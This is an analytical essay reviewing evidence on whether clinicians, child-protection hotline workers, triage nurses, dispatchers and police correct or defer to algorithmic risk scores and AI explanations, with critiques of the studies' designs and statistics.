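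Screening resembles triage more than diagnosis does, because screening and triage both involve deciding which cases get further attention. When a screener wrongly rejects a proposal or a nurse wrongly sends a patient to the back of the queue, nobody looks at the case again soon, so the mistake may never be noticed. If written reasons have the same effect at a triage desk, they would be most dangerous beside a low urgency level, where supporters of explanations hoped they would alert staff to omission errors.

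However, the standard of comparison is weaker than in medicine, where a hospital can at least find out whether a patient deteriorated. The panel judged which proposals were promising when nobody yet knew which would succeed, so an evaluator who sided with the AI against the panel may sometimes have been right.

### Why experts sometimes resist

A second experiment by Xu and colleagues, with 153 primary care physicians, seems much more encouraging. The physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases and gave up to three possible diagnoses. With the AI's help, the share whose first diagnosis was right rose by about 21 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whatever kind of explanation they saw. Overall, accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and by 25.8 with only the AI's prediction and confidence, although the difference may be due to chance.

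In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while laypeople use the explanation to form an opinion. This plausibly explains why the same explanation could mislead one person and not another. It also fits the advantage of asking nurses to judge a case before they see the AI's advice.

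But the experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Working alone, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5 per cent of cases. Each saw an average of about 2.5 wrong predictions, so if that rate also held for those cases, all 153 physicians together had only about 44 correct diagnoses that wrong advice could spoil. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. To measure resistance, the researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

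A comparison with 320 medical students is more informative, because they did the same task with equally difficult photographs. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. This is some evidence that training protects people against deference, but the measure doesn't distinguish deference from lack of knowledge. Someone who ignores the AI and misdiagnoses the two or three patients it gets wrong also counts as deferential.

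The physicians were also less resistant when they saw the AI's prediction and written explanation before making their own diagnosis. The share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher than when they made their diagnosis first. No other kind of explanation produced as large an increase among physicians.

Elsewhere, expertise has not reliably protected people from bad explanations. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant prescribing in which explanations for incorrect predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions worse. *AI Consilium* mentions a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses presented, though they contained a fair number of errors. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an early report on the screening study, reports that written reasons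 influenced evaluators' subjective judgements at every level of expertise.

A likely explanation is that expertise helps when it lets people reach an answer without the AI. A dermatologist who recognises a common rash can see that the AI's label is wrong. But an expert screener can't tell in the same way whether a new idea is promising, and a physician can't tell which antidepressant will suit a new patient. Triage involves both kinds of judgement. An experienced nurse can see that a patient is struggling to breathe, but she can't see whether a man who looks well will deteriorate tonight. Her experience should help her reject a wrong triage level more in the first case.

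The people who have most to gain from a good explanation are also likely to be the ones a bad explanation misleads most. Nicolson and colleagues cite a chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations could help clinicians who were not specialists in the task but gave specialists no significant benefit. In Xu and colleagues' study of members of the public, deferential participants were less accurate than the others before they saw the AI's advice, at 65.8 per cent compared with 72.5 per cent. Some intensive care staff suggested showing explanations only to the newest nurses, but those nurses may be the least able to reject a wrong one.

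### Facts that staff can check and conclusions they can't

The type of explanation probably matters as much as who reads it. Fok and Weld argued that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and most of the explanations in these experiments couldn't be used that way. The sonographers could see that two images looked alike, but not whether the similarity indicated the age of the fetus. One complained that the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the image in front of her.

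People can confirm that a reason is true and still be misled by it. A layperson could see that the two halves of the irregular mole did not match, but could not tell whether this made it a melanoma, and confirming the mismatch may have made the diagnosis seem more likely to be right. Similarly, a triage nurse could confirm that a patient's vital signs are normal and become more confident in a triage level that is wrong because the patient's record is incomplete.

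Fluent text seems to make this worse because it joins the fact and the conclusion into one account. Xu and colleagues suggest that people must partly interpret a heat map or a set of images themselves, while a written explanation does this for them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tests this idea in a large experiment that varied how persuasive the text was. More persuasive text made no meaningful difference to accuracy compared with a prediction alone. It may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, though the researchers treat both results as exploratory.

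Hospitals can't avoid the problem just by choosing well-written explanations. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), researchers tested explanations with high quality scores on five tasks and found that they were not as useful as their scores suggested. The tests used language models in place of human users, so the result is only weak evidence of how staff would behave.

Reasons seem most promising at a triage desk for catching errors in the patient's data, but none of these researchers planted mistyped measurements or missing histories to see whether reasons helped clinicians find them. In Vienna the values were random, and the image studies had no measurements to retake. Reasons might help clinicians find bad data even if they do little to help them find bad predictions. If so, a tool could show the inputs behind a triage level without adding text to justify it.

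None of the experiments took place in a live queue with patients waiting. The physicians in Vienna worked through binders of records, and the other participants judged images, proposals or written scenarios. Under pressure, nurses might ignore the explanations, which would prevent both the benefit and the harm, or they might glance at them and feel reassured.

A hospital could test whether explanations help by showing them to half of its triage nurses, chosen at random. Randomising nurses is better than randomising patients, because a nurse who learned something from the explanation for one patient would apply it to the next. Senior clinicians would then decide the correct triage level for each patient without seeing the model's level, to identify where the model was wrong. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 40 per cent in the share of wrong levels that nurses reject,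 the hospital would need about 350 wrong levels in each group, or roughly 3,500 patients in all if the model is wrong about one patient in five. In practice it would need more patients, because each nurse's decisions resemble one another, and more again if the model made fewer mistakes.

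## Whether hotline workers correct wrong scores

Researchers can give volunteers wrong advice, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to test call workers with false scores for real children. After Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its hotline tool in August 2016, a software fault caused workers to see some scores calculated from wrong data. The county disclosed the fault, so researchers could examine what the workers had done.

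The workers saw a score without any reasons for it. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own view of each case.

### From a call to an investigation

In Pennsylvania, state staff first sort reports by type. The county must investigate every report of abuse as state law defines it, but can decide whether to investigate reports of neglect, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). In the paper's data, 85 per cent of reports alleged neglect.

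A call worker reads the allegations and looks up the family's history, such as earlier reports, arrests and time in foster care. She then runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate the report, and a supervisor reviews her recommendation. If the county investigates, a different caseworker visits the home, talks to people who know the family and has 60 days to finish. The call worker almost never hears what happened, so she has little chance to learn from her mistakes.

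Each of the tool's 20 score bands covers an equal share of cases, so equal steps in the score aren't equal steps in risk. With a similar tool in Colorado, a child with a score of 1 has less than a 0.5 per cent chance of removal from home within two years. The chance is 14 per cent at a score of 15 and 48 per cent at a score of 20. An error of a few points therefore matters much more near the top of the scale than in the middle.

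The first version of the Allegheny tool predicted both removal from home and another call to the hotline, and it displayed the higher of the two scores. But the rule requiring a supervisor's approval for scores of 18 or more applied only to the removal score. A worker could therefore see a 19 that required no approval because it came from the predicted risk of another call.

Later versions of the tool predict only removal. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, a high score for further calls could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The department's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) dates the second version to December 2018, a year after the last calls that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. Their results therefore concern a version that the county has since replaced.

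### What workers did with the wrong scores

When a worker ran the tool, the software looked up the family in the county's databases. Because of the fault, some of these searches returned zero when they should have returned a positive number. The model could therefore score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none, although the worker could still find those reports in the records.

De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores with corrected data and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some were far apart. A few differences had a legitimate cause, such as staff later identifying a different person as the alleged perpetrator. The researchers left out reports that the county had to investigate by law and reports about families already under investigation. This left 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, some from before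 the county began using the tool and some from after.

They first checked whether workers used the tool at all. The county investigated about 45 per cent of these reports both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it was already investigating as many as its resources allowed. But the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent among reports with a recalculated removal score of 18 or more, and fell among those with low and moderate scores.

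The table shows how often workers investigated reports when the displayed score was right and when it was wrong.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports labelled as needing approval to set aside | 66% |
| Reports that had this label by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, which was right or too high | about 30% |

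The county called the label in the first two rows a "mandatory screen-in", but workers and their supervisors did not investigate about a third of the reports that carried it. They were more likely to set a report aside when the label was wrong, but they still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled reports. The 9-point difference in the table understates the gap between right and wrong labels, because the 66 per cent includes the wrongly labelled reports. If between a tenth and a quarter of the labels were wrong, workers investigated 67 to 69 per cent of the correctly labelled reports, a difference of 10 to 12 points.

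Workers did better when the score was too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated those whose scores were too low about twice as often as the others. If they had gone by the score alone, they would have investigated both groups equally often. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. They therefore avoided many of the omission errors that the faulty scores could have caused.

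Investigators' findings support the workers' choices. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case and offered the family services in more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Investigators don't see the score, so it can't have influenced them directly. But they did see the family's history, and a long history might lead both a call worker and an investigator to take a report more seriously.

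Workers corrected scores much less when they were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated these reports about as often as reports with a correct score. De-Arteaga and colleagues found this somewhat surprising and did not explain it. One possible reason is that a worker has more to fear from setting aside a report about a child in danger than from sending an investigator to a safe home. It may also be easier to notice that a score is too low, because records can contain a clear reason for concern, such as three earlier reports, but nothing as definite to show that a score is too high.

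Commission errors of this kind still do harm. An investigation can frighten a family, and if the county can carry out only a fixed number of investigations, it also takes the place of one that another child may need.

### Correcting a score or looking past it

The recalculated score is what the model would have predicted from the correct data, and the model can be wrong even then. A worker who set aside a report with a recalculated score of 19 may have known that the children were safe with their grandmother, but her decision would count as a mistake in this comparison.

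Workers could also appear to correct a score without noticing the error. Suppose two reports both show a score of 12. The first family has a short history, and the score is right. The second family has had four earlier investigations, which the software counted as zero, so its score should have been 18. A worker who ignores the tool and reads the records will be more likely to investigate the second family, as she would if she had recognised the error. The study shows that workers did not depend on the score alone, but it doesn't show how often they thought a score was wrong.

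Workers can't have ignored the tool completely, because they chose different reports to investigate once they had it. But they may not have been responding to the score itself. After the county introduced the tool, workers investigated more of the reports that should have had the mandatory label, apparently whether or not the label appeared. If the label had caused the whole increase, the investigation rate for reports that lost it because of the fault should have stayed near the old 58 per cent. Running the tool may have prompted workers to study a family's history more closely, whatever score it displayed. Few reports had very large errors, though, so the investigation rates for those reports are uncertain.

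De-Arteaga and colleagues also doubt whether newer staff would do as well. The workers in their study had learned to make these decisions from the records before the tool existed, but several of the call workers Kawakami and colleagues later interviewed had not.

### The Colorado trial

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested a similar tool in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. They asked whether children came to less harm when the staff who decided on investigations could see a score, but they did not look for wrong scores.

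In this county, small teams decide whether to send an investigator to a family. Three or four teams meet each weekday morning, each with about five members and at least one supervisor. One member typically looks up the family's records while another takes notes. After hearing the caller's account read aloud, the team can consult the score. The members then talk until they all agree. The teams send an investigator to about 30 per cent of families.

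The score, which also predicts removal from home, depends mainly on the household's past contact with child protection and uses nothing from the current report. The agency limited the tool's information partly to remind workers that their diligence and expertise mattered. Workers did not have to consult the score, and no score required them to investigate.

Before the trial, workers practised on examples in which the score alone would lead them to the wrong decision. State law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, even when the child has no history and so gets a low score. The agency should not investigate if the caller describes something that isn't legally abuse or neglect, even when a long history gives the child a high score. At the end of the trial, supervisors still correctly described the score to the researchers as a summary of the family's history,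 not of every danger to the child.

The software randomly assigned each household to have its scores displayed or hidden, and the household kept that assignment if somebody reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it, and may have looked at it in others without noting it.

Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records, to avoid judging the agency by its own decisions. Their "harm index" gives equal weight to six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect, including injuries, emergency visits that better care might have prevented, and exposure to drugs or alcohol.

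| Outcome | Change when teams could see the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index | down 0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions | down 21% | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions | down 13% | 0.112 |
| Children in the worst 1 per cent of the index | down 60% | 0.004 |

A fall of 0.05 standard deviations is small but not trivial. Children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children, so the fall is about a ninth of that difference. The 21 per cent fall in injuries means about 3 fewer admissions for every 100 children, from roughly 17 to 13 or 14.

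The evidence is encouraging but not strong. The p-value for the index is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the p-value for injuries is above it. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit before the trial, but they had not specified how to combine them or planned to examine the worst 1 per cent. When they counted the separate visits instead, the fall was 13 per cent and the p-value was 0.10. The estimated fall in injuries has also changed between versions of the paper, and was 29 per cent in the January 2025 version (Grimon and Mills, 2025).

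Teams investigated children with high scores about as often as children with low ones, whether or not they could see the scores, and seeing the scores did not lead them to investigate more children overall. So if the tool did protect children, it was not because teams followed the score. But teams seem to have chosen better which children to investigate when they could see the scores. Investigators found injuries on 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6 per cent when it had not. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm afterwards when the team had seen a score, which suggests that fewer of them had been in danger.

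One possible explanation, based on the teams' notes, is that a team that sees an 18 already knows the family has a long history, so it can spend its time asking what has changed. With the score available, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The benefits were concentrated in harder cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills accept that seeing any number might have had some of this effect, by reminding teams to think about the family's past.

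They also estimated whether a rule that forced teams to investigate the highest scores would have helped. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the score was hidden but only 0.1 above when it was visible. Teams that could see the score had apparently already found most of the children whom such a rule would have caught. The comparison involved few children and had a p-value of 0.07.

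The trial can't show whether one worker alone would have done as well, because groups made every decision. In a group, a colleague could object if somebody gave the score too much weight. Larger teams did not clearly reduce harm more than smaller ones, but the researchers had no individuals to compare them with. A triage nurse usually doesn't have four colleagues to consult or fifteen minutes to discuss a decision.

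### Scores without reasons

Neither tool showed workers why a particular family had its score. In Colorado, workers knew what kinds of information the model used and what it predicted, but the designers and the county had agreed not to disclose which inputs the final model used. In Allegheny, the screen did not display the values the software had looked up.

Workers instead had independent access to the call and the records. This was particularly useful in Allegheny because the fault affected the data that reached the model but left the original records intact. If the records themselves had contained the wrong history, the worker and the model would have made the same mistake, unless the caller said something that revealed it.

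De-Arteaga and colleagues see two ways that showing reasons with the scores could have changed the outcome. A worker who had four earlier reports open and read "no earlier reports" on the screen might have realised that the software was broken. If she had told a supervisor, she could have protected every later family, whereas workers who quietly looked past the wrong scores left the fault in place. But a worker might also have believed the message and never opened the records. She would then have made more omission errors than she did with the score alone.

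Neither study tested adding explanations, so nobody knows which effect would be larger. The studies show that staff can sometimes work around a wrong score without an explanation, but an explanation might still have helped, and staff might do worse in a job where they can't check the facts themselves.

A county could test this without showing false scores for real families. It could give workers past reports with the names removed, put zeros into some of the histories, and show half the workers the inputs behind each score. Researchers could then count how many workers investigated the altered cases and how many noticed the fault. Workers might be more careful than usual because they knew they were being tested, but this would apply to both groups.

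### Where staff followed the score

Workers in Allegheny moved towards the score, but teams in Colorado did not. Three other recent studies help explain this difference, although they also disagree with one another.

Rittenhouse and colleagues used 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019 to study whether Allegheny County's tool affected the gap in investigation rates between Black and White families. Before it had the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child. The tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points.

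Most of the change came from reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap narrowed by 6 points from about 9. The tool raised the rate of investigation mainly for these reports, which the county investigates by default. A worker who runs the current version on such a report sees the words "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and still needs a supervisor's approval to set the protocol aside. The same default applies to every family, so workers have less room to treat families differently.

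The county also seems to have missed fewer children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports that workers set aside but where the county removed a child from the home within the next six months. These fell from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent of reports about White families and from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent of reports about Black families. The proportional fall was larger for White families, which fits the idea that workers had previously set aside too many high-risk reports about them.

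These results come from comparing the years before and after August 2016, so another change at that time could explain part of them. The overall gap also partly widened again in later years, though it stayed narrower among the highest scores. Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county.

In Colorado, teams that couldn't see the scores were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than another child with a similar score. That gap almost disappeared when teams could see the scores. Seeing a low score may have reassured teams that were about to send an investigator. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

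*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors received a score along with the usual case records and decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. With the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk received services or went into foster care, and little changed for the others. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

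Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found almost the opposite pattern in a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, only teams that met in the morning, not those that met in the afternoon, could see the score. Access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and made no clear difference to high-risk ones. The effect faded over time, even though teams consulted the score more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff had either learned what they could from the tool or stopped paying attention to it.

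Haim and Vaithianathan's study is the weakest. They say they compared how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, but they also say that earlier time records were too unreliable to tell morning meetings from afternoon ones, which would make the comparison impossible. After the tool was introduced, morning teams investigated 48 per cent of reports and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average score was the same for both. Morning teams may always have investigated more, or they may have received different kinds of report, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the score.

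| Agency | What a high score required | Effect on high-scoring cases | Effect on low-scoring cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | Supervisor's approval to set the report aside | More investigations | Fewer investigations |
| Colorado trial | Nothing | No clear change in investigations | No clear change in investigations |
| Northampton | Supervisor kept discretion | More services and foster care | Little change |
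| Western county | Nothing | No clear change in investigations | Fewer investigations at first |

The rules attached to the scores explain some of the disagreement. In Allegheny, the default is to investigate a report with a top score. A worker who wants to set one aside has to persuade a supervisor, so investigating is easier. Teams in Colorado and the western county had no such rule, and neither investigated more of the reports with high scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues warn that a tool without a default may have different effects from Allegheny's.

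That can't be the whole explanation, because supervisors in Northampton acted on high scores while keeping their discretion. But they were choosing which cases deserved closer scrutiny, and a family's long-term risk may be more relevant to that choice than to a hotline team's decision about whether to investigate. Hotline teams also have a new allegation to consider, which the score in Colorado and the western county left out. And someone deciding alone may give a score more weight than a team that has to agree.

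Hotline teams can also have good reasons not to investigate a high-scoring family. In Colorado, 30 per cent of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another visit might have done little good despite the high risk.

The Colorado teams did not disregard the tool either. If a team investigates one child with a score of 18 instead of another with the same score, the share of children with that score whom it investigates stays the same. Researchers who measured only how closely decisions matched the scores would conclude that the tool had no influence, although it may have changed which children the team chose.

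None of these studies changed the rule while keeping the tool and the staff the same. The closest comparison comes from the western county, where the screen showed a colour as well as a number. Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just below and just above the points where the colour changed. Most of the colour changes did not lead to more investigations, but teams investigated more of the reports just above the line between orange and red than just below it, even though the predicted risk was nearly the same and the county had never told them what red should mean.

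## Whether following or overriding the model improves triage

Managers who trust a triage model want staff to follow it more often, arguing that each override replaces a tested prediction with one person's hurried judgement. Those who favour staff discretion argue that staff know things the model doesn't, and that a rule against overrides would leave its mistakes uncorrected. The child-protection studies offer some support for both views. Allegheny County's workers often disregarded scores that were too low, but the county also seems to have missed fewer children after it made investigation the default for the highest scores.

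What matters is how often staff are right when they disagree with the model. Suppose there are only two urgency levels, so that whenever a nurse and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. Then

final accuracy = model's accuracy + override rate × (share of overrides that are right − share that are wrong)

If a model assigns the correct triage level to 80 of 100 patients, a nurse who never overrides it also gets 80 right. A nurse who overrides it for 10 patients, correcting 7 errors and introducing 3, gets 84 right. One who overrides it for 40, correcting 16 errors and introducing 24, gets 72 right. Pressing staff to agree with the model more often therefore helps nurses whose overrides are mostly wrong but harms those whose overrides are mostly right.

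### TriageGO at three emergency departments

The largest test of this in emergency triage was of TriageGO, a tool that proposes a triage level and gives reasons for it. Taylor and colleagues (2025, *NEJM AI*) compared 174,648 visits to three emergency departments during the 180 days before and the 180 days after the departments adopted the tool. At triage, nurses recognised 83.1 per cent of the patients who needed critical care after adoption, up from 78.8 per cent before.

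Nurses who often agreed with the tool outperformed the model alone, and nurses who agreed less often did worse. A nurse who always agreed would only have matched the model, so the nurses who beat it must have gained from the cases where they overrode it. The result therefore favours overriding the model rarely and correctly, rather than every nurse agreeing with it more.

Accurate nurses will tend to agree with an accurate model even if they never look at it, so a link between agreement and accuracy doesn't prove that other nurses would improve by agreeing more. Suppose there are two triage levels and the model is right 80 per cent of the time. One nurse working alone is right 85 per cent of the time and another 65 per cent, and all their mistakes are independent. The first nurse will match the model on 71 patients in 100 and the second on 59, although the model has influenced neither of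 them. Nurses' shifts may also differ, and those who mostly see straightforward patients will find it easier both to agree with the model and to be right. To test whether agreeing more improves accuracy, a hospital would have to change how readily nurses agree, for instance by asking a randomly chosen half of them to get a second opinion before they override.

The improvement over time could also have other causes. Two successive half-years fall in different seasons, with different illnesses and levels of crowding, and the departments may have changed their staffing or training. Nurses can also recognise more critically ill patients simply by rating more people as urgent, which makes everyone else wait longer. To isolate the effect of the reasons on the screen, a study would need a third group of nurses who saw only the proposed level.

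*Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), a companion study that Taylor also worked on, concerns differences between groups of patients. Its main findings appear in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, a notice for a promotional talk by Hinson and others. According to the notice, the tool improved the detection of severe illness, "especially for marginalized groups", and patients' wait for initial care fell by 33 per cent, but it gives no figures for any group. A hospital that wanted to check the claim would also need to compare overrides between groups, because nurses could undo a fairer recommendation by downgrading some patients more readily than others.

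Three of the seven people who wrote the equity study, including Hinson and Levin, list a post at Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, part of Danaher. According to the funding statement, no grant paid for the work and everyone did it as part of their job, so the company presumably paid for some of it. No department without a stake in the tool has reproduced the figures yet, though these ties don't make them wrong. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, found that most studies of such systems covered a single centre and that few properly measured whether clinicians accepted the advice.

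### Nurses and a model forecasting the same admissions

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) seems to show that nurses add nothing to a model's prediction, which would leave little reason to protect their overrides. In September and October 2024, 574 triage nurses at six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York answered yes or no to whether each patient would be admitted. The study compared 46,912 answers with the forecasts of a model that predicted admission for any patient with at least a 30 per cent chance of it.

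| | Nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted patients forecast correctly (sensitivity) | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| Other patients forecast correctly (specificity) | 85.7% | 88.9% |
| "Yes" forecasts that were right | 52.2% | 60.6% |
| All forecasts that were right | 81.6% | 85.4% |

The model did better in every row. The last row is the least informative, because most of these patients went home and answering no every time would have been right for 80.6 per cent of them.

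However, the model's inputs included the nurses' triage notes and the urgency level they had assigned, which was one of its three strongest single predictors. A nurse who noticed that a patient looked grey could record this in her note or assign a more urgent level, and a correct forecast based on that information would be credited to the model. The study therefore compares a nurse's yes-or-no prediction with a forecast that already reflects much of her judgment.

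The attempt to combine the two was also crude. Nover and colleagues gave the model and the nurse one vote each and predicted admission if a majority voted for it. With two voters, that appears to require both to agree, so a nurse could veto an admission the model predicted but could not add one it missed. Accuracy was 86.2 per cent with the combined rule and 86.7 per cent with the model alone, using a 50 per cent probability cut-off for this comparison. At that cut-off the model identified only 45.3 per cent of the patients who went on to a ward, so a rule that could only remove predicted admissions was unlikely to help.

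A model that makes fewer mistakes than nurses overall can still be wrong in many of the cases where they disagree. In the main comparison, the nurses made roughly 1,800 more mistakes than the model. If they disagreed with it on 6,000 patients, the model would have been right about 3,900 of them and the nurses about 2,100. It would be a mistake to follow the nurses in every disagreement, but also a mistake to ignore them if there were some way to identify the 2,100 patients they were right about.

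A nurse's confidence may help show when to override the model. Nover and colleagues cite a study by Cameron and others in which nurses predicted admissions less well than a simple score overall, but better than the score when they were confident. Cameron's team proposed letting nurses overrule the score only when they felt certain. The Mount Sinai nurses could answer only yes or no, so they could not express how certain they were. Digital Health Insights' *AI outperforms nurses at predicting ER admissions in Mount Sinai study* (2025) reports that the researchers thought this format might have hidden some of the nurses' reasoning. The model also ran offline, so no nurse saw its predictions or could override them.

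### When nurses changed the computer's level

At a Canadian hospital, software applied the Canadian Triage Acuity Scale, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent), and nurses could change the result. According to a summary in Physician's Weekly, they did so for 19,566 of 229,744 patients (8.5 per cent), mostly moving them to a more urgent level.

The researchers compared outcomes among patients whose level had changed. Patients nurses put at levels 1 and 2 died, needed an intensive care consultation or were admitted to hospital at least as often as those the computer had put there. At levels 4 and 5, these outcomes were rarer among patients placed there by nurses than among those placed there by the computer. The nurses had evidently moved sicker patients out of levels 4 and 5.

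This is good evidence that the overrides carried information, but weaker evidence that they saved anyone. When a nurse moves a patient from level 4 to level 2 and he later dies, his death counts at level 2 instead of level 4. Level 4 then looks safer even if he saw a doctor no sooner. A doctor who sees "level 2" on a chart may also admit the patient more readily, which would make the nurse's decision look right. The comparison also leaves out the 210,000 patients whose level stayed the same, and nurses perhaps should have moved some of them.

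In Taiwan, nurses seem to have helped by moving children out of the most urgent level. *Validation of a five-level triage system in pediatric trauma* covers 45,364 injured children, of whom nurses gave 1,144 (2.5 per cent) a different level from the one the standard system proposed. Of the children the system placed at level 1, 44.6 per cent needed a hospital stay and 16.8 per cent needed emergency surgery. Of those the nurses placed at level 1, the shares were 51.1 and 19.3 per cent. Both shares rose by about 15 per cent in relative terms, as they would if nurses took roughly one child in eight out of level 1 and none of those children needed a hospital stay or emergency surgery. If so, the nurses freed places at the front of the queue with no apparent harm to the children they moved.

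Overrides by experienced staff don't always improve predictions. US federal probation officers can override a statistical tool's estimate of whether someone will reoffend. *Risk Assessment Overrides* found that nearly all of their changes raised the person's risk level, and that the changes did not improve prediction. Probation officers have to guess at conduct months away, whereas a nurse can see the patient, who may be visibly ill. Recognising breathlessness differs from predicting who will deteriorate tonight in a similar way. This suggests that discretion is most useful where staff can observe something current that the model lacks.

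### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Unlike these studies, the Copenhagen trial mentioned earlier randomly assigned who saw a recommendation. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that analyzed emergency calls and updated its estimate every second. When the estimate crossed a threshold, the software randomly displayed or suppressed an alert. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician.

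The trial's analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of them with the alert and 90.5 per cent without it, a difference that may be due to chance (p = 0.15). Recognition took 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. Over the whole period, the model found 85.0 per cent of arrests and the dispatchers found 77.5 per cent, so Blomberg and colleagues concluded that an accurate model was not enough and that staff also needed confidence in it.

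The trial was less able to detect a benefit than it appears. It included only calls that the model had already flagged, and dispatchers recognised nine in ten of those arrests unaided. Even if they had followed every alert, recognition would have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, yet the researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 10. A rough calculation from their counts suggests that the true effect lies between 2 points worse and 7 points better, and a 7-point gain would be most of the possible improvement.

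Dispatchers also had reason to doubt the alerts, since 82 per cent were false. Across both groups, dispatchers missed 54 arrests that the model had detected. To catch all 54 by following every alert, the service would have had to send a full cardiac-arrest response to another 1,519 calls where nobody's heart had stopped, or about 28 for each additional arrest caught. That would have increased its lights-and-sirens ambulance dispatches by 2.7 per cent. A city with spare ambulances might well accept this, but on a busy night the service would have to divert some of those vehicles from other emergencies.

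The main result can't settle that trade-off because the researchers removed false alerts from the analysis after randomisation. It therefore measures whether alerts prevented omission errors, but not whether they caused commission errors. The same dispatchers also handled calls with and without alerts, so what they learned from the alerts could have improved their work on the other calls and narrowed the difference. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that, in hindsight, they should have taught dispatchers more about the model.

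Dispatchers recognised 93 per cent of the arrests with an alert but began instructing the caller in resuscitation in only 65 per cent. Some callers could not reach the patient, an obstacle that an alert cannot remove.

### Spain's VioGén score

Spanish police use a risk score from a system called VioGén to decide how closely to protect women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and VioGén estimates the risk of another assault. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* describes the estimate as a weighted sum of the answers. About 60,000 cases are active at any time, according to *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021), and officers use a second form to reassess the risk over time. Protection ranges from occasional discreet checks on the woman at the lowest risk levels to an alarm button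 at the highest.

Officers can raise the score by hand. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes this as a safeguard, because ambiguous questions or a badly timed interview could make the score too low. Eticas reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases, and concludes that the decision "is being left to an algorithm".

The 95 per cent figure can't support so strong a conclusion. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a 2014 study, and The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that Eticas had only limited data. Officers can raise a score but not lower it, so the figure includes cases where they thought the score was too high as well as cases where they agreed with it. It also combines all risk levels, although accepting a top score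 leaves a woman with the most protection and accepting a low one may leave her with almost none.

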